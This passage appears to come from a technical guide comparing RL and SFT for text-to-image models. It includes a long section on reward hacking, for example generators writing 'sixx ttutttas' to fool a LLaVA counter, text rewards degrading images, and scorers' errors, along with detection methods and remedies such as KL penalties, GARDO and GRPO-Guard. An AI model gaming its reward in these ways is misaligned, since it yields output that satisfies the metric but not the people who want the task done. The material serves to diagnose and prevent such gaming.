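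RL also learns from bad images. If SFT trains only on the best of the six giraffe pictures, it never uses the one with eight giraffes, which becomes less likely only because other pictures become more likely. RL pushes the model away from that picture directly. In a group of 24, SFT on the best image also discards the other 23 after the developer has generated and scored them. DPO uses one bad image per group, and it came second to Flow-GRPO, which uses every image in the group.

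The third explanation is that RL optimizes only the score, while SFT trains the model to match everything in the example images. If the score measures realism, RL can improve realism too. *RealGen* (2025) uses detectors of AI-generated images as its reward, so the generator learns to avoid the signs they detect. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for portraits that covers anatomy and the texture of skin and hair, and reports more realistic images after RL.

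Finally, SFT copies whatever its dataset contains. When the examples are the model's own images, they include its usual plastic skin and odd colours, and each round of training can reinforce these flaws. This may be why SFT lowered HPS v2 in DisCo and over-saturated the images in DPOK. Copying is an advantage when the examples are real photographs, because the model picks up real skin and light without anyone having to write a rule for them. This is the strongest argument for using SFT to improve realism, but these comparisons barely test it.

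### Whether SFT had a fair chance

The comparisons differ in what they kept equal:

| Study | SFT data | What was equal | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Starting model's images, weighted by reward | 20,000 images each | Scorers and people |
| Liu and colleagues | Best image in each group | Group size and reward | The reward itself |
| Borse and colleagues | Best image in each group | Prompts and their order; SFT trained for longer | Face checks and HPS v2 |
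| Mao and colleagues | Not described | Not described | People and scorers |
| *Arena-T2I Hard* | Own images, filtered by reward | Starting generators | Gemini |

In the study by Borse and colleagues, SFT had 33 hours and RL had 13, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the results. Liu and colleagues gave each method groups of the same size, and generating images takes a large part of the compute. In both studies, SFT also chose its examples online from the model's own attempts. Online selection therefore explains part of the gain, about half in DisCo, but a substantial part comes from the way RL uses the scores.

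The data is a bigger concern. A careful developer would do more than take the best image from each group. Half of the starting model's counting images are correct, so a group of 24 should contain about a dozen usable examples. The developer could keep all of them except those with visible defects, and add photographs. None of the comparisons above tests RL with a hand-designed reward against SFT on such data, with people rating the realism of both.

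### Whether RL only makes lucky images more common

A sceptic could argue that RL teaches the model nothing new and only makes its occasional successes more frequent. If so, a developer could get the same result by generating several images and keeping the best. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public Flow-GRPO version on 398 new prompts. The selection took place when generating images, without any further training. In one of the tests, a person looked through up to eight images from the starting model until one was correct:

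| Prompts | At least one of the starting model's 8 images is correct | One RL image is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without a position (319) | 86% | 76% |
| With a position (79) | 52% | 92% |

For prompts that don't specify a position, just three images from the starting model were enough to match one from the RL model. The sceptic is largely right about these prompts, because the starting model can already draw the correct image and SFT on well-chosen samples would have plenty of good examples. For prompts that do specify a position, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", the starting model often produces no correct image. A developer who generated eight images for each of these prompts would have nothing to train on for about half of the prompts.

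The person looked at the starting model's images one after another, which may have made the judgements somewhat generous. But the same pattern appeared when automatic judges or vision-language models chose the images. RL led by 34 to 48 points on position prompts in every test that people judged, and was never clearly ahead on the other prompts.

Other results also suggest that RL does more than give extra weight to images that score well on the reward. If that were all it did, the odds of a correct image should rise by a similar factor for every prompt. They rose about sixfold on average, but the factor varied between prompts by much more than chance would explain. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved 3 that the RL model didn't. With another 896 attempts at those 20 prompts, the starting model solved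 10 of them. RL mostly makes rare successes common, and for a few prompts the successes were so rare that Bhatnagar never found one.

The study also found that a detector can overstate RL's advantage. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the starting model, people judged 70.4% of its choices correct, compared with 75.9% of single RL images. The gap was 10.8 points instead of 5.5 when measured with a detector similar to GenEval's, which accepted 90% of the correct RL images but only 79% of the correct images from the starting model. GenEval could overstate RL's lead over SFT for the same reason, although SFT models that learn from images chosen by the detector might also benefit from its bias. Having people judge a sample of images from both models would settle whether the lead is overstated.

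### The case for better SFT data

Research on language models offers some support for the idea that SFT's main problem is its data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes an influential comparison by Chu and colleagues, who tested models on text and visual tasks and concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. They still found SFT necessary as a first step, because it stabilises the answer format before RL begins. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes their conclusion about generalisation. In its experiments, ordinary SFT generalised as well as RL, and sometimes better, once the researchers chose suitable training data.

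These models generate text, not images. A correct written answer can be a good training example even if its style is plain, but an image with the right number of giraffes and bad fur does some harm, because the model also learns texture and lighting from it. Good data should therefore matter at least as much for images as for text, but this doesn't show that it would let SFT match RL on counts and positions.

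Two studies of image generators partly address this debate. *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025) trains a generator to check its first image and try again. After SFT, the generator tended to accept a faulty first image, and after RL it was better at noticing the fault. The paper concludes that SFT memorises and RL generalises. But the RL model had more training in total, because it had also been through SFT, and the tests covered only simple images.

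*ReasonGen-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before generating an image. SFT alone was not enough. The paper attributes this to the training examples, which a GPT model wrote and which did not always contain the kind of reasoning that leads to the best images. This result supports using better examples as much as it supports using RL.

### Which one to use

The choice depends first on whether a program can tell good results from bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, recommends staying with SFT if it can't. In one of the guide's own runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Similarly, a developer who wants images to look like natural photographs, but has no reliable measure of that, is safer fine-tuning on a few thousand good photographs than training with a weak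 reward.

RL makes more sense than supervised fine-tuning when the requirement is easy to check and the model already meets it some of the time. Object positions are the clearest case, since the starting model often gets them wrong and choosing among several generated images helps little. RL also greatly improves counts, colours and text, but for these, choosing among several images is worth trying first.

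Choosing among several images needs no training, but each prompt costs more. On an NVIDIA A100, Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds for one image and 28.7 seconds for generating 16 and picking the best. The number of prompts after which RL becomes cheaper is

prompts = 3,600 × training hours / (28.7 − 1.75)

The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates about 2,000 GPU hours for the GenEval model. At that figure, training would save as much compute as it used after roughly 267,000 prompts. The recipe that reached the same GenEval score in 90 hours on faster GPUs would need only about 36,000. A team that needs a few thousand pictures for a single project can skip the training. A public service would pass either number quickly, and its users would also get their images sooner.

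If the model almost never succeeds, RL has almost nothing to reward, and SFT should come first. The training examples then have to come from a source other than the model, such as photographs, a stronger generator or scenes drawn by a program. SFT can also teach a skill that the model needs before RL can start. For example, the starting model in *ReasonGen-R1* could not switch from writing text to generating an image by itself. In the experiment without SFT, the researchers had to insert the signal to start an image after the model finished its text.

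Many developers now use SFT first and then RL. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026), vision-language models removed images with visible defects or poor captions, people reviewed the rest, and SFT used the images that remained. The developers then applied RL based on DiffusionNFT because they found that SFT alone did not fully capture qualities such as coherent composition and reliable prompt-following.

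A developer with a hand-designed reward can first use SFT on carefully chosen photographs to set the look of the images, then use RL to work on the counts and positions. The counting rule does not reward keeping that look, so the developer should save the model after SFT and compare every RL checkpoint with it.

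## Recognising reward hacking

Black reported an early case of reward hacking in an image generator in 2023, after using DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, briefly described each picture, and the reward was how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered, as measured by a metric called BERTScore. The generator learned to write text that looked roughly like the requested number instead of learning to draw that many animals, and LLaVA took the text as the count. In one picture, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

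Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which text in a picture misleads a vision model about the picture's contents. A person would spot the problem at once, but a developer who watched only the average reward would have seen steady progress. An object detector is much harder to mislead in this way. Under the counting rule from *Flow-GRPO*, a picture of eight turtles when the prompt asked for six would score 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, regardless of any text in it.

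The same LLaVA reward had a milder effect on prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched these prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, which the reward was not designed to encourage. Black suggests that this may be because the pre-training data shows animals doing such things mostly in cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. Only the second would be a weakness of the scorer, but either way the change in style would be a drawback for a developer who wanted photographs.

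### One generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues compared what different rewards do to the same model. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, for three passes through one set of prompts, or about 3,000 steps. Separate runs used HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS together with the detector. Each reward improved its own family of metrics and made others worse:

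| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Detector score, ORM | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Detector score | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |

The run that combined HPS and the detector was steadier and made moderate gains on both rewards. Its colours were still too strong, because most of the improvement came from HPS. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) did not rise consistently under any reward. In the run with HPS alone, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there.

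Every run also produced badly formed objects. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. They also scored the runs with their own defect detector, and none of the four rewards meaningfully reduced defects.

Failing to remove defects is different from causing them, though. The realism scores that GPT-4o gave on the WISE benchmark are less alarming than the pictures:

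| Reward | Realism, Janus-Pro-1B | Realism, Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |

On the small model, realism rose under every reward. If hacking means ending up worse than the starting model, these runs weren't hacked in terms of realism, despite the tennis rackets. On the larger model, realism fell under HPS and under the detector, and rose slightly under the other two. The small model's realism was probably so low at the start that almost any training that made its objects easier to recognise also made them look more real, while the larger model started higher and had more room to get worse. No people rated these pictures, and GPT-4o may have missed some of the defects.

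The falling scores in the first table need similar care. HPS is higher for pictures with vivid backgrounds, and detector training produces plain ones, so a lower HPS after detector training could partly reflect a change of style. A few strange pictures or one falling score are a reason to compare the trained model's pictures with the starting model's, but they aren't enough to establish reward hacking.

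### Correct words in a ruined picture

The clearest example of reward hacking with a hand-written rule comes from He and colleagues, who trained a generator using Flow-GRPO with a text reward and asked for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it. The text score went up while the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artifacts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, in which the model covers the picture with gigantic lettering.

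Both results make sense because edit distance depends only on the characters, and large letters with little around them are presumably the easiest for a text reader to recognise correctly.

The storefront is a single example of this failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Li and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a text reward alone, with a KL penalty, as a baseline for their own method. Text accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.96. HPS v2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.290 and Aesthetic Score from 5.52 to 5.48, while ImageReward rose from 0.93 to 0.99. The changes in these last three scores are small and in different directions, so a text reward can double accuracy without an obvious collapse in the other scores.

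### Whatever the rule leaves out can change

Wang and colleagues call a set of different outputs with the same score an equivalence class. A sharp image of a storefront and a noisy one belong to the same class if both signs read "GARDO", so the reward does not favour the sharp one.

The unscored parts of a picture can change through drift, the random movement that McAllister and colleagues found in Flow-GRPO's updates, or because the change helps the score. A plain background leaves a detector fewer things to mistake for an extra giraffe, and a blurred street leaves a text reader fewer stray shapes to mistake for letters. The plain scenes in the detector runs seem to have the second cause, since one would expect a reward for detectable objects to produce them.

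A developer can often tell reward hacking from random drift by repeating the run with a different random seed. Random drift should damage different things each time, while a change that raises the score should appear in every run and get stronger as training continues. Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point helps against both, but only changing the reward removes the incentive for reward hacking.

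### Scorers make mistakes, and training finds them

Preference models are accurate only on pictures like those they learned from, as He and colleagues point out. Detectors and text readers have the same weakness. This matters more in training than it might on a random sample of pictures, because training makes high-scoring pictures more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

How much damage this does depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a checker passes every correct picture and also passes 3% of the wrong ones:

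| Correct pictures | Correct and passed, per 1,000 | Wrong but passed, per 1,000 | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

Wrongly rewarded pictures matter little when the model succeeds half the time, but when it succeeds 1% of the time, they make up most of what training reinforces. If they share a trick, the model will learn it. This may be what happened with the turtles, if Stable Diffusion 1.4 was better at writing something like "six" than at drawing six of anything. This risk is another reason to train on prompts that the model already gets right some of the time.

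Some scorers make more mistakes than others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured how often four scorers picked the image that people had preferred. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, 88% each. One of the two test datasets came from the team's own earlier work, as did ICT, so the newer scorers may have had some advantage. The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the weakest scorer, CLIP, and followed all four:

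| Steps | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the CLIP gain came in the first 200 steps, with almost no drop in HP. In the last 100 steps, CLIP gained another 0.7 points while HP lost 3.4. Stopping somewhere after step 200 would have kept much of the CLIP gain and avoided most of the HP loss. The timing may not carry over to Flow-GRPO, because this run backpropagated through the reward instead of using trial and error.

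The ICT score kept rising throughout, although ICT is one of the two most accurate scorers. Like CLIP, it mainly measures how well the picture matches the text, so it would not have revealed the reward hacking. A scorer is only useful for detecting reward hacking if it measures something that the reward doesn't, and even an accurate scorer may not do that.

### Pressure without a stopping point

Some prompts can't score as high as others. A good picture of an empty car park will probably never get the aesthetic score of a good picture of a mountain lake. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores varied from prompt to prompt. Many training methods ignore this and minimise

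loss = C − reward

where C is the same target for every prompt. Once the car park is as good as it can honestly get, the loss still favours a higher score, and the only way left to raise it is to exploit the scorer. Ba and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a shared target can cause hacking on some prompts.

The problem is that the pressure continues after a prompt reaches its own ceiling. The constant C isn't really the cause, because adding 10 to it would leave every update unchanged. The updates depend only on how the reward changes when the picture does.

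Flow-GRPO has no fixed target, but it can have the same problem. Suppose six pictures of the car park get HPS scores of 0.301, 0.301, 0.300, 0.300, 0.299 and 0.299. No one could see a difference of 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation still turns these scores into advantages of 1.22, 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 and −1.22, a stronger push than the giraffe pictures got for a correct count. Wang and colleagues list this magnification of negligible differences among the causes of hacking in image generators.

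With a counting rule, a prompt stops affecting the model once all its pictures get the maximum score. This is an advantage of hand-written rules over preference models, which almost never give two pictures exactly the same score.

The advantage disappears if the rule rejects good pictures, as GenEval's position rule does with some correct pictures of a suitcase under a table. These pictures never get the full reward, so training keeps moving the suitcase away from the table until the rule accepts the picture.

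Optimising the reward without limit also reduces variety. If one kind of picture scores slightly higher than all the others, the model earns the highest reward by making only that kind. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the loss of diversity as a tendency of reward maximisation, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. A counting rule gives all correct pictures the same score, so it doesn't push the model towards any one of them. But it doesn't reward variety either, so random drift can still narrow the range.

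### How preference models and hand-written rules differ

Hacking a preference model tends to change the whole look of a picture. The Aesthetic Score that Black used as a reward was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, so DDPO turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. The drawings arguably matched what the raters liked, but they wouldn't have helped anyone who wanted a photograph of an animal.

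When the reward is a hand-written rule, the part of the image it scores is often fine. For example, a storefront sign may correctly read "GARDO" while the rest of the image is damaged, so a correctness test alone won't reveal the problem.

Preference hacking is harder to catch with automatic scores because different preference models tend to give high scores to the same qualities. In the HPS run of Hong and colleagues, Aesthetic Score rose along with the reward. In the experiments of Ba and colleagues, training on HPS raised Aesthetic Score from 6.28 to 6.34 and ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.18. Someone who used these as held-out scorers would have taken the result for a general improvement. With a detector reward, preference scores can at least fall, as they did for Hong and colleagues, but most of these scorers did little better than guessing at telling clean pictures from defective ones.

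Detector rewards can fail in both ways, since they combine a hand-written rule with a trained network.

### Can a model hack a rule with no learned part?

A hand-designed reward can be hacked if it measures the wrong thing. The incompressibility reward in Black et al. depends only on JPEG file size, and DDPO raised it by adding sharp edges and fine noise to images of animals. With more training, the animals disappeared and only noise was left. Training with the opposite reward, which favours small files, removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained.

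The noise is a clear case of reward hacking if the designers wanted richly detailed animals, but if they only wanted large files, training succeeded. Removing the network from a reward eliminates the scorer's recognition errors, but it doesn't close the gap between what the rule measures and what people want. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, for language models, people often assume rewards are safe from hacking when a program can check the answers, but that such rewards cover only a narrow part of the task.

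Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR) is a less clear case of reward hacking. When Li and colleagues gave their VVR-trained model an ordinary prompt that included a vase, it drew the vase as a flat shape without shading. Average scores on general prompts also fell slightly, from 5.52 to 5.48 for Aesthetic Score and from 0.300 to 0.294 for HPS v2.1.

The verifier never scored the vase, so the flat style did not come from a scoring error. The model was trained on 96,000 prompts about simple shapes, where shading did not raise the reward, and the flat style carried over to other subjects. Most other scores rose, and people usually preferred the trained model's pictures to the starting model's on ordinary prompts, so the flat vase is better described as a side effect than as reward hacking. A developer who cares about shading would still want to know about it, and would have to check pictures of more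 than circles and squares to find it.

### Catching it early

Average scores can hide a problem that affects only some prompts. In a separate experiment, Black trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward and no KL penalty, and used Aesthetic Score as a check. The pictures still looked good when the run had scored 20,000 of them, but the Aesthetic Score for "four wolves in the park" fell noticeably before the run reached 25,000. This happened on only one of the four prompts, so an average over all four would have made the fall look smaller. It therefore helps to plot scores separately for each type of prompt.

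Ba and colleagues propose two further numbers, based on comparing each trained picture with the starting model's picture for the same prompt. The joint domination rate is the share of pictures that improve on every scorer. The joint collapse rate is the share that get worse on every scorer. These were the results after training on HPS:

| Measure | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Better on HPS | 88% |
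| Better on ICT | 50% |
| Better on HP | 42% |
| Better on CLIP | 37% |
| Better on all four | 8% |
| Worse on all four | 3% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks. If the four scorers were independent and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, about 6% of the pictures would improve on all four, so 8% is hardly better than chance. The low collapse rate isn't very reassuring either, because HPS was the reward and seldom fell. Calculating both rates from held-out scorers only would avoid this problem.

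He and colleagues use disagreement between scorers to find suspicious pictures within a batch:

disagreement = (share of the batch the picture beats on the reward) − (average share it beats on other scorers)

Suppose a picture of a storefront scores higher than 90% of the batch on the text reward, 20% on Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward. Its disagreement is the first figure minus the average of the other two, or 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Looking at the 50 pictures with the highest disagreement is more likely to uncover an exploit than looking at 50 random ones.

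The formula has a weakness with hand-written rules because it doesn't count ties as wins. Once 90% of the signs are correct, a picture with full marks scores higher than at most 10% of the batch, so its disagreement can't exceed 0.10 however bad it looks. This happens late in training, when the damage is likely to be greatest. At that stage it is better to look at the pictures with full marks that have the lowest held-out scores.

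A vision-language model can also check for hacking directly. Ba and colleagues collected pictures showing mild, early damage from each reward and had a model summarise what had gone wrong. A vision-language model then used these summaries to judge pictures at fixed intervals during training. On 200 examples labelled by experts, GPT-4o matched their labels 90.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 87.5% and GLM-4.5V 84%. Each check with GPT-4o cost $0.015, and all the checks together made up about 0.4% of the cost of training.

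Such a judge is best at finding the kinds of damage shown in its examples and might miss new kinds. It is also the same type of model as LLaVA, which accepted "sixx ttutttas" as six turtles, so people should still check some of the pictures themselves.

The table lists the most common symptoms and how to check each one:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Words or numbers that nobody asked for | A vision-language scorer reads text as evidence | Count the objects with a detector, and ask a different judge about unrequested text |
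| Correct text with huge letters, noise or a blurred background | The text rule scores only the characters | Compare full-size pictures with the starting model's |
| Plain scenes with a few well-separated objects | Such objects are easier to detect | Test prompts that also describe a setting |
| Objects pulled apart that should overlap | The position rule rejects overlapping boxes | Have people review the pictures that the rule rejected |
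| Very bright or saturated colours | The taste of a preference model | Compare pixel statistics with photographs of similar subjects |
| Photographs turning into drawings or cartoons | The scorer favours that style, or the model associates it with the subject | Ask a judge about style on prompts that don't specify one |
| Extra limbs, warped objects or merged bodies | The reward doesn't measure structure | Show people pairs from the trained and starting models |
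| Nearly the same picture from every seed | One kind of picture scores highest, or random drift | Compare similarity between seeds with the starting model's |
| Flat shading or missing texture on ordinary prompts | Habits from simple training scenes | Generate pictures from general prompts at every checkpoint |
| Reward still rising while unrelated scores fall | Errors in the scorer, or pressure beyond a prompt's ceiling | Plot scores by prompt type and compare with earlier checkpoints |

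## Keeping the model close to its starting point

The first group of remedies keeps the reward unchanged and limits how much training can change the model. The starting model already makes reasonably sharp and varied pictures, so a model that stays close to it should keep those qualities even if the reward doesn't measure them.

### What the penalty charges for

The usual tool is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. With Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler, each denoising step follows a bell curve. The trained model and the starting model have bell curves of the same width, so only the centres can differ. This gives Liu and colleagues an exact formula for one step:

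D = (Δt / 2) × ( σₜ(1 − t) / 2t + 1/σₜ )² × ‖ v_new − v_start ‖²

The last factor is the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict for the same half-finished picture. The factors before it form a weight that depends only on the sampler. Training subtracts β × D from the objective, and the developer chooses the strength β.

For the pixel at t = 0.5, with a noise level of 0.7 and a step of 0.1, the weight is 0.158. If training changes the predicted velocity by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, D is 0.158 × 0.1² = 0.0016. Doubling the change in velocity quadruples D.

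The penalty depends on how much the velocities change and at which step, regardless of the effect on the picture. Adding a missing giraffe is penalized as much as smearing a coat if both alter the velocities equally at the same step. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the penalty's weight is proportional to (1 − t)/t, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, late in sampling, as at t = 0.9, early in sampling. Layout settles early and detail late, so the penalty is much smaller for rearranging objects than for changing their texture, which suits a reward for counts or positions.

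A second formula, which He and colleagues use, describes the model that would result if training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

p_new(x) ∝ p_start(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here p(x) is the probability of generating picture x, and r(x) is its reward. Because of the penalty, two pictures with the same reward keep their relative frequency, even if they differ in ways the reward doesn't measure. If the starting model draws four crisp giraffes 20 times as often as four smeared ones, so does the trained model, although the counting rule scores them equally.

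### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, and measured quality on general prompts:

| Reward | Penalty | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
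| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Both GenEval models got 95% of the test prompts right, but the one without the penalty had a far lower DeQA score. The text models differed in the same way, though by less.

With PickScore as the reward, quality held up without the penalty, probably because PickScore measures much the same things as the quality scores. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this loss of variety, which the scores in the table can't measure because each rates one picture at a time.

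DeQA detected deformed objects no better than chance in Hong and colleagues' 202-pair test. The table is therefore good evidence that the penalty prevents blur and noise, but weaker evidence that it prevents anatomical errors. Liu and colleagues also saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts even with the penalty.

### Why stopping early is not the same

Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to a saved checkpoint, before the damage becomes serious. If the penalty only slowed training, stopping an unpenalised run early would produce the same model in less time. Liu and colleagues conclude from their learning curves that the two methods are not equivalent in practice, because the penalised runs eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised ones with image quality intact.

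The likely reason is that Flow-GRPO's updates include random drift. The penalty continually counteracts this drift while the reward sustains the useful changes, whereas early stopping limits both.

The penalty slows training. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy on the text task after 600 steps was 0.92 without a penalty and 0.86 with one. On GenEval, the scores after 2,000 steps were 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with one. With DiffusionNFT, a run without a penalty reached 0.94 in 400 steps, while a run with one was at 0.72 by then and had only reached 0.90 after 1,200.

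### The case against the penalty

The penalty also holds back good changes. Under the second formula, a correct arrangement that the starting model almost never draws stays rare compared with an equally correct one that it draws often. He and colleagues tested this with a hard counting task. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and also tested prompts for 10 and 11:

| Model after 2,000 steps | Trained counts | 10 objects | 11 objects |
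|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The stronger penalty removed most of the improvement on the trained counts. Longer training might have recovered some of it, since every run stopped at the same step.

Mao and colleagues, who developed Adv-GRPO, found that the penalty lowered scores by a larger amount. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it. Text accuracy reached 0.91 without the penalty and 0.80 with it. They also found that the penalty made the pictures look worse, and they call it fragile because a large penalty weight, β, restricts learning while a small one fails to prevent hacking.

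This seems to contradict the ablation by Liu and colleagues, in which the penalty lowered PickScore by just 0.10. A stronger penalty or a shorter run could explain the difference.

Some models may not need a penalty. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) raised their model's GenEval score from 61% to 93% without one and saw no clear hacking on their other metrics, though their generator works with discrete tokens.

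### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, tries to keep the protection without the delay. It makes three changes.

First, it applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks unreliable. He and colleagues rank the pictures by how much the reward disagrees with two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, and initially apply the penalty to the top 10%. That share grows by a tenth if average disagreement rises above its highest value in the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if it falls below the lowest.

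Once most signs are correct, the top-ranked pictures are the correct ones that score lowest on those two metrics. But in the 202-pair test, Aesthetic Score tended to be higher for the defective picture, so it may be a poor guide to which pictures need the penalty.

Second, GARDO updates the reference, the model from which the penalty measures distance. The current model becomes the new reference whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. This lets the model keep improving, but the penalty now limits only how fast the model changes, so small changes can add up over a long run and take it far from the original.

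Third, GARDO gives more credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. A vision network called DINOv3 turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the method finds the distance dᵢ from picture i to its nearest neighbour. Then

new advantage = Aᵢ × dᵢ if Aᵢ is positive, and Aᵢ otherwise

Suppose two correct giraffe pictures both have an advantage of 0.97. The first is nearly a duplicate of another picture, at a distance of 0.05, while the second is at a distance of 0.30. Multiplying each advantage by the distance gives new advantages of about 0.05 and 0.29. Negative advantages stay the same, so the model can't gain anything by making a strange, incorrect picture.

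These are the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Higher diversity means that pictures from the same prompt differ more:

| Training | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
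| GenEval, penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On the text task, GARDO nearly matched the unpenalised run's accuracy and kept the starting model's quality. On GenEval, it kept the full task score, but its HPSv3 score ended below the starting value. Most of the gain in diversity came from the third change; diversity was 19.98 without it. GARDO also did well on the counting task, scoring 77% on the trained counts, 38% on 10 objects and 18% on 11.

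The GARDO paper also reports Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to decide which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 is the better check on reward hacking. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity still fell by a third, to 14.57.

A much simpler change also helped a little. He and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying tiny score differences. On the unpenalised text run, HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32 and accuracy fell by only a point, but quality was still well below the starting model's.

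### A leak in the clipping

Flow-GRPO's other limit is clipping the probability ratio. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRPO-Guard* that this clipping fails for good pictures and that the failure causes much of the over-optimisation.

The old network's bell curve produced each value in the batch, so the values cluster around the old centre. If an update moves the centre in any direction, those values become less probable on average. For a bell curve,

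average of log ρ = −(shift of the centre)² / (2 × variance)

which is never positive. In the pixel example, the centre moved from 0.471 to 0.481 with a standard deviation of 0.221, so the average of log ρ is −0.001. That looks negligible, but the clip range in these experiments is only 0.0001. One pixel can still land on either side by luck. Over the thousands of values in a picture, the luck mostly cancels and the downward shift remains.

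Wang and colleagues found that in Flow-GRPO, ratios never rose above the upper bound at any denoising step and fell below the lower bound almost only at the last step. The upper bound therefore did not limit updates from high-scoring images, including those that scored well by exploiting the reward.

GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back to log ρ so that its average returns to zero, then rescales log ρ so that one clip range works at every step. It also evens out the size of the updates, reducing the difference between steps from about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO to 2.5-fold.

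Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and averaged three quality scores (HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the starting model scored 1.00. For FLUX.1-dev, the ordinary method was DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO.

| Generator and reward | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, ordinary | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
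| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

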